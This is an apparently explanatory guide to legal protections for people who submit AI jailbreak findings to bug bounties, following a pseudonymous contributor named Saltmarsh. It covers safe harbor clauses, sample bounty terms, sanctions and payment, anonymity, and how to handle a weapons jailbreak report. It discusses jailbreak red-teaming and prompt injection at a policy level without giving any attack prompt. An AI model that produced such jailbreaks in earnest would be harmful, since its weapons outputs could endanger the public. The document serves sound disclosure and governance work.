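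The second option is to protect only people the company has identified and vetted. OpenAI, for example, has a network of outside testers who apply to join, and it commissions them for particular projects. This approach suits questions about weapons, where a mistake could be irreversible. A company can also give known testers more freedom, for example by switching off automatic suspensions or letting them use an unguarded model, and it knows whom to contact about unusual activity on an account.

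However, the company then chooses its own critics and can drop one who embarrasses it. People it turns away may stop testing or keep their findings to themselves.

The third option is to let universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested giving each institution its own access keys so that the developer could trace activity to that institution. The institution would choose its researchers and answer for misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. A researcher could use a pseudonym with the developer while the institution knew their real name. The developer would also find it harder to exclude people for criticizing it.

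The proposal doesn't specify what answering for misuse would involve. If the university risked only losing its access, it would have a reason to supervise people but wouldn't face ruinous debt. If it had to compensate every victim, its lawyers would probably approve very few projects. Companies could also undermine the idea by accepting only a handful of friendly institutions.

| Situation | Protection for conduct | Protection for vetted people | Protection through an institution |
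|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist without an affiliation follows the rules | Protected | Unprotected unless the company admits them | Unprotected unless an institution accepts them |
| A filter suspends an honest contributor | Contributor must show that the activity was part of a test | Company can check its list | Institution can confirm the project |
| A contributor secretly sells a jailbreak | Loses protection if someone discovers the sale | Loses protection, and the company knows whom to sue | Loses protection, and the institution also has to answer |

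An organizer can combine these options. It can promise everyone that it won't sue over testing that follows the rules, since that promise doesn't give anyone access to a more dangerous system. It can protect the accounts of pseudonymous contributors inside a closed test with harmless targets, where a mistake does little damage. For weapons questions, it should protect only the accounts of people it or a trusted institution has approved. An institution that accepted unaffiliated people with good records would make this rule fairer to hobbyists.

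### HackerOne's AI safe harbor, clause by clause

HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research on January 20. Companies that run programs on its platform can choose to adopt it and display a badge. HackerOne's older safe harbor for conventional security research applies to new programs unless the company opts out. Saltmarsh should check for the AI badge and then read the program's scope, because adopting the AI safe harbor doesn't expand the list of systems that contributors may test.

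HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* begins by classifying good-faith AI research as authorized activity. This is more useful than a mere promise not to sue, because liability under the federal hacking law depends on authorization. If Saltmarsh has permission before starting, Saltmarsh can also show it to a prosecutor as evidence.

The specific promises cover research that someone reports "while this program is active". Read literally, they leave out a contributor who tests for a week and finds nothing to report. An organizer that adopts the statement should add that the promises also cover unsuccessful tests.

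The company then exempts the research from conflicting usage terms "on a limited basis". It also promises not to sue contributors or report them, even if they bypass technical protections. Together, the exemption and the promise address claims for breach of contract and circumvention. The company doesn't promise to restore a suspended account. Saltmarsh could argue that the exemption removes the reason for the suspension, but would have no deadline or appeal procedure to rely on.

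If somebody else takes Saltmarsh to court, the company will make it known that the research was in good faith, but only if Saltmarsh asks and the company has the relevant information. The company doesn't offer to pay for a lawyer.

HackerOne's definition of good faith is broader than the Justice Department's. It includes testing for an "unintended outcome" as well as for security flaws, so it easily covers a jailbreak that produces a weapons recipe. It also leaves out the word "solely", and that omission helps contributors who want both to improve safety and to win money. They must still avoid harm and use what they learn primarily to make the system or its users safer, though nobody can fully verify the second condition.

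HackerOne lists withholding a finding unless someone pays as one example of possible bad faith. This makes sense as a rule against extortion, but it fits poorly with a bounty like 0DIN's, where contributors can ask roughly what a finding is worth before revealing the details. An organizer with such a process should state that using it isn't bad faith.

The protection applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a bank adopts the statement for a chatbot that runs on another company's model, the bank can authorize Saltmarsh to test the chatbot, but it can't waive the model developer's claims. 0DIN has the same problem with other companies' models.

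HackerOne advises contributors to ask before doing anything that might fall outside the definition, but its statement doesn't name anyone to settle a disagreement. In separate guidance, HackerOne recommends that the company and the researcher try to agree on whether research was in good faith, instead of the company deciding alone. If they can't agree, they should look to accepted practice. HackerOne also opposes withdrawing protection retroactively. GitHub reserves the sole right to decide whether someone broke its bounty rules accidentally or in good faith. HackerOne's approach is fairer to contributors, although accepted practice may not settle many disputes in a field as new as AI testing.

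The statement does not require contributors to give their names, so someone who uses only a handle can qualify for protection. But HackerOne now verifies people before they submit to paid programs, so anyone who refuses the check can rely on the statement only in an unpaid disclosure program that has adopted it.

### The EU code and proposals in Congress

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. For their most capable models, signatories agree to give independent outside evaluators free access and not to take legal or technical action against them in retaliation for testing the models or publishing their findings.

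Evaluators keep this protection if they follow the company's disclosure procedure and avoid conduct such as intentionally disrupting the service, misusing confidential user data, endangering public safety or using findings to make threats. A company generally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. These terms are good models for a bounty's rules because they mostly describe behavior. But companies select evaluators using published criteria, so Saltmarsh probably wouldn't qualify just by entering an open contest under a handle.

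The US Congress does not appear to have enacted a general safe harbor for outside AI testers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would prohibit retaliation against people who report AI dangers at the companies they work for. It mainly covers working relationships, so a contest entrant who has never had a contract with the developer would struggle to rely on it. Organizers shouldn't suggest that a bill protects contributors before it becomes law.

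### Claiming protection without a name

An organizer can offer a promise to everyone who follows its rules, and Saltmarsh can accept by following them, without giving a name. The difficulty is showing later that the promise applies to Saltmarsh.

Suppose the organizer accuses Saltmarsh of copying a customer's files. Like the clinic in the ransomware example, the organizer could sue Saltmarsh as a John Doe, then seek a court order for an internet provider's records. A lawyer might be able to oppose that order without revealing Saltmarsh's name, but a court could eventually require disclosure. Staying anonymous would be even harder if Saltmarsh wanted to sue the organizer for breaking its promise, because US courts let people sue under a pseudonym only in exceptional cases.

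Saltmarsh would also have to prove that they submitted the report. One way is to create a pair of linked digital keys, include the public key in the original report and keep the private key secret. Saltmarsh could later sign a message with the private key, and anyone could check the signature against the public key. A valid signature would show that the message came from the person who sent the report, or from someone with access to that person's key. Dated copies of the rules and a list of session numbers would help show which rules applied at the time and what Saltmarsh did.

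An organizer should protect contributors whose recorded conduct follows the rules unless it has evidence of a breach. If it required proof that they hadn't sold a copy of a jailbreak, nobody would qualify for protection, because no contributor, named or anonymous, can prove that.

An account suspension is much easier to challenge anonymously. Saltmarsh can log in to the appeals page or sign a message, then refer the reviewer to the relevant sessions. The reviewer needs to determine whether the activity was part of the test, and can do so without knowing Saltmarsh's legal name. A promise to restore accounts may therefore be more useful to a pseudonymous contributor than a promise not to sue.

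### What a private promise cannot do

A company can make access to its own computers lawful by permitting it, but it can't waive criminal law, including the laws on dangerous content. Prosecutors can bring a case even if the company objects. So an organizer can promise not to report permitted testing to the police, but it shouldn't promise that nobody will prosecute.

A safe harbor can't bind third parties either. If a jailbreak reveals a patient's diagnosis, the patient can still complain to a regulator or sue. If Saltmarsh tests another company's model for an independent organizer, that company can still close Saltmarsh's account. The organizer should try to get a written promise from the developer before the bounty opens, and tell contributors if it can't get one.

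When a report affects another company, GitHub notifies the contributor before sharing the report's technical content, and shares it only if the other company promises in writing not to sue or contact the police. GitHub shares the contributor's name only with their written permission, but warns that a court could order disclosure.

An organizer that copies this policy needs a plan for a company that refuses to promise anything. Otherwise, the organizer would have to either keep its word to Saltmarsh and leave people exposed to a dangerous flaw, or warn the company and break its word. A better rule would let the organizer send an urgent warning without the company's promise, provided it removes anything that could identify the contributor.

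A safe harbor can't authorize a payment that sanctions law forbids. The organizer should keep the rules on protection separate from the rules on payment, so that contributors don't assume that qualifying for one means qualifying for the other.

### Clauses for a bounty's terms

The following clauses are for an organizer that tests its own model. An outside organizer would need the developer to agree to the first three. A lawyer should adapt all of them to the program and the places where contributors live.

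The organizer should begin by giving permission in advance and covering each kind of legal claim.

> **Permission.** You may test the systems listed on this page in the ways we describe. We will not sue you or report you to the police for testing that follows these rules, including under hacking, copyright or contract law. If our usage policy conflicts with these rules, these rules apply to your test. This promise covers you even if you find nothing and even if we do not know your name. We may need your name before we can give you access to some tests or pay you.

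Next, it should replace a general requirement of good faith with requirements for conduct that it can at least partly check. Wanting money, fame or a job is not a reason to withdraw a contributor's protection.

> **Your conduct.** Use only the account and test system we give you. Stop when you have shown the fault. Send us the prompt and session number within three days. Do not open other people's files, run harmful code outside the test system, or threaten to use or publish a finding. Do not share the method with anyone else until we have fixed the fault or 90 days have passed, whichever comes first. You may negotiate a reward through our normal process.

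Ninety days is a common period in software security, and Longpre and colleagues use it in their proposal. The rule against sharing also gives the organizer grounds to act if it finds evidence of a private sale.

> **Your account.** If we suspend your account during a permitted test, send us the session number. We will restore the account within two business days unless we have evidence that you broke these rules. We will extend your contest deadline by the amount of time you lost.

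This last sentence is important when only the first winner gets the full reward. Without it, an organizer could restore an account as promised and still make Saltmarsh lose the prize.

The organizer also needs someone with no stake in the result to decide disputes. A small program could pay a university security researcher by the hour to do this. Contributors should be able to appeal under their handles.

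> **Disputes.** If we think you broke a rule, we will tell you which one and show you the evidence, unless this would put someone in danger. You can reply using your handle. If you and we still disagree, an independent reviewer named on this page will decide within 30 days. We will accept the reviewer's decision, but you may still go to court.

Contributors should not lose protection for honest mistakes, since they are trying to make an unpredictable system misbehave. Intent is difficult to prove, but an organizer can often see whether a contributor stopped.

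> **Losing protection.** You lose protection for conduct that breaks these rules, but not for earlier testing that followed them. You keep protection after an accidental breach if you stop as soon as you notice it and tell us within 24 hours. We will not withdraw protection without evidence of a breach. Using a pseudonym or a VPN, or strongly criticizing our company, is not evidence. We will not apply a new rule to testing you did before we announced it.

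If Saltmarsh opens a stranger's file by accident, closes it and reports the session that evening, Saltmarsh keeps the protection. If the logs show that Saltmarsh then opened 40 more files, the organizer can withdraw protection from that point without determining motive.

Contributors who give their names need to know who will see them. If an organizer used those names to investigate critics, others would be less willing to agree to an identity check.

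> **Your identity.** We use identity documents only to check your eligibility, enforce bans, prevent duplicate accounts and meet our legal duties. The people who judge your findings cannot see these documents. We will not give your name to another company without your written permission. We will disclose your name if the law requires us to, and will tell you first if we legally can. We may also give it to the police if we have credible evidence that you used a finding to hurt someone or plan to do so.

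Some outputs are too dangerous to disclose on the ordinary timetable. The organizer should define this category narrowly, because a company could otherwise call any embarrassing finding a severe hazard and keep it secret.

> **Severe hazards.** Stop at once if the model gives what looks like usable help with a weapon that could kill many people, or a working attack on a real system that could endanger lives. Do not copy or test the output. Send us only the session number through our emergency contact. We may pause your account, warn other companies or the authorities without naming you, and extend the 90 days. An independent reviewer must approve any extension and review it every 30 days. A pause does not mean you did anything wrong and does not affect your reward.

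The terms include the promise about the reward because contributors might otherwise hide the most serious findings to avoid a pause. The promise covers only money they could lawfully receive, so the final clause should explain the limits.

> **What we cannot promise.** We cannot stop prosecutors, other companies or people affected by your test from taking action. We cannot make illegal material legal to possess. We cannot pay you if sanctions law forbids it. If you are unsure whether a rule covers your plan, ask us before you start. You can ask without giving your name.

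## Handling a valid finding from someone who will not be identified

Suppose an American developer has adopted terms like these for its chatbot. It offers $25,000 for a universal jailbreak on weapons topics and pays only people who have verified their identity. Someone using the name Saltmarsh, who never joined the closed test, finds a jailbreak with an ordinary account. Saltmarsh writes to the developer that one prompt gets answers to any question about chemical weapons, offers to prove it, asks for $25,000 in Bitcoin and refuses to give a real name.

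The developer has to decide separately whether to accept the report, fix the fault and pay. A bounty's terms can make these look like one decision. For example, 0DIN's terms don't say that anyone will warn the model's developer if a contributor refuses to give a name and the agreement falls through.

### Accepting the report and fixing the fault

On Monday the developer replies with a case number and asks for a general description of the fault. It also tells Saltmarsh that it can't pay without an identity check. It has to say so before it receives the prompt, because otherwise Saltmarsh might hand over weeks of work expecting to be paid. If Saltmarsh still wants to proceed, the developer provides a secure form and asks for the prompt without the model's answers.

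On Tuesday two authorized employees run the prompt in a closed system against a fixed set of questions. Whether it works does not depend on who wrote it. If it works, engineers can block that prompt the same day, search recent activity for other people using it, and start on a fix that also stops variations.

If the developer waits for Saltmarsh's passport before fixing the fault, anyone else who finds it can exploit it. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to one advanced model, according to the disclosure newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). The developer therefore can't assume that only Saltmarsh has found this fault.

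The main legal reason to hesitate before accepting the report is the ban on receiving services from a blocked person. The US rules on cyber sanctions, published in the Federal Register (2022), exempt personal communications only if they transfer nothing of value, and a prompt that could earn $25,000 has some value. Still, OFAC does not appear to have penalized anyone for reading an unsolicited report.

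If the developer finds evidence that Saltmarsh is blocked, such as a wallet address on OFAC's list, it should talk to a lawyer before writing back, because the same rules forbid negotiating contracts with blocked people. The rules still allow the developer to fix its own model.

### Whether and how to pay

If the developer paid Saltmarsh in Bitcoin without a name, it would take on the sanctions risk and might have to withhold tax. Paying would also be unfair to contributors who submitted their passports because the terms required it.

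| Option | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid disclosure channel | Saltmarsh can report at once without documents | Gives people who need money no reason to report |
| Public credit under the handle | Builds a record that could lead to invitations | Worth little to someone who wants money; could promote someone who also sold the method |
| Holding the reward until Saltmarsh verifies a name | Lets Saltmarsh change their mind | Leaves the developer with an open commitment |
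| Intermediary that checks the name and pays | Saltmarsh gets the money and the developer never learns the name | Saltmarsh has to trust the intermediary; the developer keeps some sanctions risk |
| Donation to charity | Saltmarsh can't spend the money on a crime | Doesn't establish whether Saltmarsh is under sanctions |
| No reward or credit | Simple, and no sanctions risk from a payment | The next person may go to a private buyer |

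An intermediary that learns the name is the best option if Saltmarsh is hiding only from the developer or the public.

If Saltmarsh refuses that too, the developer can hold the reward for a fixed period, such as a year, and credit the finding to the handle in the meantime. HackerOne has held rewards for longer. When it stopped paying people in Russia and Belarus in 2022, it promised in its *Sanctions FAQ* to hold in separate accounts any money it couldn't pay, until the law allowed something else. Those contributors had already earned their money, whereas Saltmarsh has not met a condition of the offer.

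The terms should therefore say that the developer owes nothing until the contributor passes the identity and sanctions checks, and that the offer lapses on a stated date. If the developer already owes the reward, it can't simply keep the money, because state laws on unclaimed property generally require companies to turn over to the state money they owe that is never collected. If the developer learns that Saltmarsh is a blocked person, it may have to freeze the reward instead.

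Many companies have no suitable unpaid channel. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. About 40 percent ran a paid bounty and 16 percent an unpaid disclosure program, while 36 percent had no public way to report a fault. Among companies that make the underlying models, only 8 percent lacked a channel. Even where a channel exists, it may not accept jailbreaks, which were in scope only 27 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into the material a model reads.

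HackerOne's unpaid programs don't require identification. A developer that uses one should state in the program's scope that it accepts dangerous jailbreaks, even if its paid program excludes them. Otherwise, the reviewer may close Saltmarsh's report as ineligible without anyone trying the prompt.

### Donating the reward

Saltmarsh might now suggest giving the $25,000 to charity. The terms of 0DIN's *bug bounty program* list 21 charities that contributors can choose to receive their reward, including the Internet Archive and the Tor Project. Huntr offers to donate the reward when its payment company doesn't serve the contributor's country. Neither says that donating a reward exempts a contributor from its eligibility rules, and both exclude people under sanctions.

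A donation doesn't solve the sanctions problem if Saltmarsh chooses where the money goes. The cyber sanctions rules in the Federal Register prohibit charitable contributions made by a blocked person or in that person's name, unless OFAC authorizes them. They define property to include debts and contingent interests, which depend on a later event. If the developer owes Saltmarsh $25,000 and sends it to the Internet Archive on Saltmarsh's instructions, it has let Saltmarsh use that property. The charity could also violate the rules, because they cover receiving such a contribution.

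If Saltmarsh is a resident of Iran but not a blocked person, the developer has a somewhat better argument, because no money reaches Iran. But the developer would still be compensating someone there for work, in a different form. It should get OFAC's permission before relying on that argument.

The developer takes less risk if it makes its own gift, choosing the charity and the amount, giving in its own name and promising Saltmarsh nothing. But if it advertised a $25,000 gift for every anonymous finding, the gift would start to look like a reward again.

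Donations are more useful for contributors who pass the checks but don't want the money, perhaps because their employer forbids outside income. The developer should ask each of them before donating their reward. After the dispute over frozen rewards in 2022, HackerOne said it would donate a contributor's reward only on that person's "express instruction".

### Anonymous reports under EU law

Saltmarsh could also report the jailbreak to a government. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, requires each EU country to choose a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) to coordinate reports of vulnerabilities. The team contacts the companies concerned, helps the person reporting the vulnerability and negotiates when to publish it.

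Springlex's *Article 12 Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and a European vulnerability database* says people must be able to report to this team "anonymously where they so request". The team must then protect the person's anonymity and follow up on the report. Progress varies by country. *CVD Policy*, a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes a German government portal that takes anonymous reports and says Greece was still drafting detailed rules.

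It is unclear whether the right covers a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions. The directive defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information technology product or service that a cyber threat can exploit. A chatbot is such a service, and the jailbreak reveals a weakness in its filter. EU law also defines "cyber threat" broadly enough to include events that could harm people other than a system's users, which would cover the victims of a chemical weapon.

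NIS2 is about the security of networks and information systems. Advisera's *NIS 2 Chapter 1 Article 6* reproduces its definition of that security, which concerns their ability to resist events that compromise them. In practice, these events make data or services unavailable, alter them or expose them. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent may be working normally in all those respects, but a jailbreak that makes an AI agent reveal another customer's files is clearly such an event.

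No court appears to have settled this. Saltmarsh can send a response team a short description of the finding, without the prompt or any weapons information, and ask whether it will take the case. A team may accept a report that it has no legal duty to take, although its staff may know little about chemistry.

The directive requires governments to provide an anonymous channel, but it doesn't require developers to offer rewards through it, so it doesn't help Saltmarsh get paid. An American developer can still receive the finding through that channel and fix the fault without corresponding with Saltmarsh.

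*Mind the Gap* (2024) proposes an independent third party to monitor reports of AI security incidents and advise the organizations affected. A body with expertise in both weapons and AI could handle Saltmarsh's report better than a general response team, but it would need the authority to bring in every affected developer.

### Reading, storing and deleting the submission

The prompt is dangerous as long as it works, so the developer should let as few people as possible see it. In this case, the two testers and the engineers making the repair need it. The employee who handles payments needs only the case number and the decision. Huntr's reports are private by default, so only the contributor, the maintainers of the affected software and the site's administrators can read them. For a weapons jailbreak, the site's administrators may be too large a group to have access.

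The developer should store the prompt in an encrypted system that records who opens it, and keep it out of email and ordinary support tickets, where copies spread. If Saltmarsh sends the model's answers anyway, a tester should move them to that system and delete any other copies.

The developer can delete the dangerous answers once the testers have recorded the result and confirmed the fix, unless a legal dispute or investigation requires keeping them. It may need to keep the prompt for longer, to check that the fault hasn't returned in a later version of the model. A reasonable rule is to review stored prompts once a year and delete any that are no longer useful as tests. Payment and sanctions records have their own retention periods, but the developer can keep those records without keeping the dangerous answers.

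A working jailbreak alone doesn't usually trigger a duty to notify the authorities. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. The incidents it lists mostly involve actual harm, stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, so Saltmarsh's test probably doesn't qualify.

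The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has shorter deadlines for companies that sell digital products. Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, as CMS's *AI in every product* explains. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties can apply to a company that builds someone else's model into its own product. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

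Saltmarsh's own test isn't active exploitation if the developer's rules permit it. If the engineers find that a malicious user has already used the same method, the developer needs legal advice that day. Even then, the act may not apply to a chatbot that people use only through a website. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) notes that the act excludes cloud services, which NIS2 covers instead, but can cover remote processing that a product needs to work. Freshfields reports that the guidance EU bodies published in July 2026 on AI and cybersecurity created no new duties.

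Some warnings are sensible even if the law doesn't require them. If the prompt also works on other companies' models, the developer should tell those companies' security contacts, without passing on anything that identifies Saltmarsh. Businesses that run their own copies of the model need to know that they have to update it. According to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, a new European technical standard calls for developers to notify the operators of AI systems and to plan for faults they can't easily fix. If the prompt has exposed real people's data, data protection law's deadlines also apply.

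### Late requests for payment and extortion

Saltmarsh asked for money at the start. Other contributors send a finding for free and ask a week later whether it qualifies for a reward. This can annoy a developer, but without a threat, neither this nor asking for more than the developer wants to pay is extortion.

| Message | How to treat it |
|---|---|
| "I sent you this last week. Do you pay for it?" | An ordinary question |
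| "I will publish a summary in 90 days, whatever you decide about the reward." | A disclosure plan; discuss the date and what to leave out |
| "Other people would pay more for this." | Ambiguous; ask what the contributor means |
| "Send $25,000 by Friday or I will post the prompt." | A threat; stop discussing payment and call a lawyer |

US federal law makes it a crime to send a message across state lines or national borders that threatens to damage someone's property or reputation, with intent to extort money. In *United States v. Jackson* (1999), a federal appeals court held that a threat to someone's reputation is wrongful if the person making it has no plausible claim to the money. A contributor who met every condition of a bounty and threatens to complain publicly about not being paid has such a claim, but Saltmarsh's claim is much weaker because Saltmarsh refuses to meet a condition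 of payment. Threatening to release a working weapons jailbreak is also much harder to justify than threatening to criticize the developer, because the release would endanger other people.

In England and Wales, blackmail is an unwarranted demand "with menaces". The demand is warranted only if the person making it believes both that there are reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. A contributor might believe that a developer owes them money, but few people could believe that threatening to publish weapons instructions is a proper way to collect it.

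If Saltmarsh makes a threat, the developer should save the messages, fix the fault as fast as it can and contact the police. It must not turn the demand into a bounty. In *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), the case about Uber's payment to hackers, the Ninth Circuit noted that the secrecy agreement did not mention that the hackers had downloaded Uber's data. It also warned that if companies could authorize a break-in afterwards, hackers could steal data, demand a ransom and then insist that the company rewrite its bounty rules to excuse them.

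A developer that pays Saltmarsh for a promise to delete the prompt can't check whether Saltmarsh kept a copy. Repairing the model weakens the threat by making any copy less useful.

### Signs of misuse

Refusing to give a name is not a sign of misuse. The developer should look at what Saltmarsh does and consider innocent explanations before deciding how to respond.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Response |
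|---|---|---|
| Uses a VPN during an identity check | Habit | Ask for a new check without it |
| Opens several accounts | Lost password; people sharing a device | Ask; allow one account and limit feedback from the grader |
| Keeps requesting weapons answers after proving the fault | Hopes for a larger reward | Pause access and repeat the rule; end access if it continues |
| Asks staff whether a recipe would really work | Wants to show that the fault is serious | Don't answer; review the earlier sessions |
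| Mentions a real target or date | Playing a role to trick the model | End the session; have senior staff review it the same day and call the police if the threat is credible |
| Submits a forged document or has someone else take the check | Fear of being identified | Ban from paid programs |
| Seems to be selling the jailbreak | Someone else found the same method | Speed up the repair, suspend any payment and ask for an explanation |

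HackerOne makes a similar distinction, letting contributors try again if it detects a VPN but permanently banning those who submit altered documents.

The developer should record what it saw and why it acted. A contributor who breaks the rules can lose safe harbor protection, but the developer should decide that separately from whether to pause the contributor's account, because it may have to pause the account before it knows what happened.

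Someone it has banned may still discover a dangerous fault. The developer should leave an unpaid channel open to that person and test any credible report. In Saltmarsh's case, with none of these signs and no threat, it could close the matter with a short message:

> We confirmed your finding and have fixed the fault. We will credit you as Saltmarsh unless you ask us not to. We cannot pay you without an identity check, but an independent company can do the check without telling us your name. This offer is open for 12 months. Please delete your copy of the prompt and any answers you saved. You can report other faults to us at any time under the same handle.
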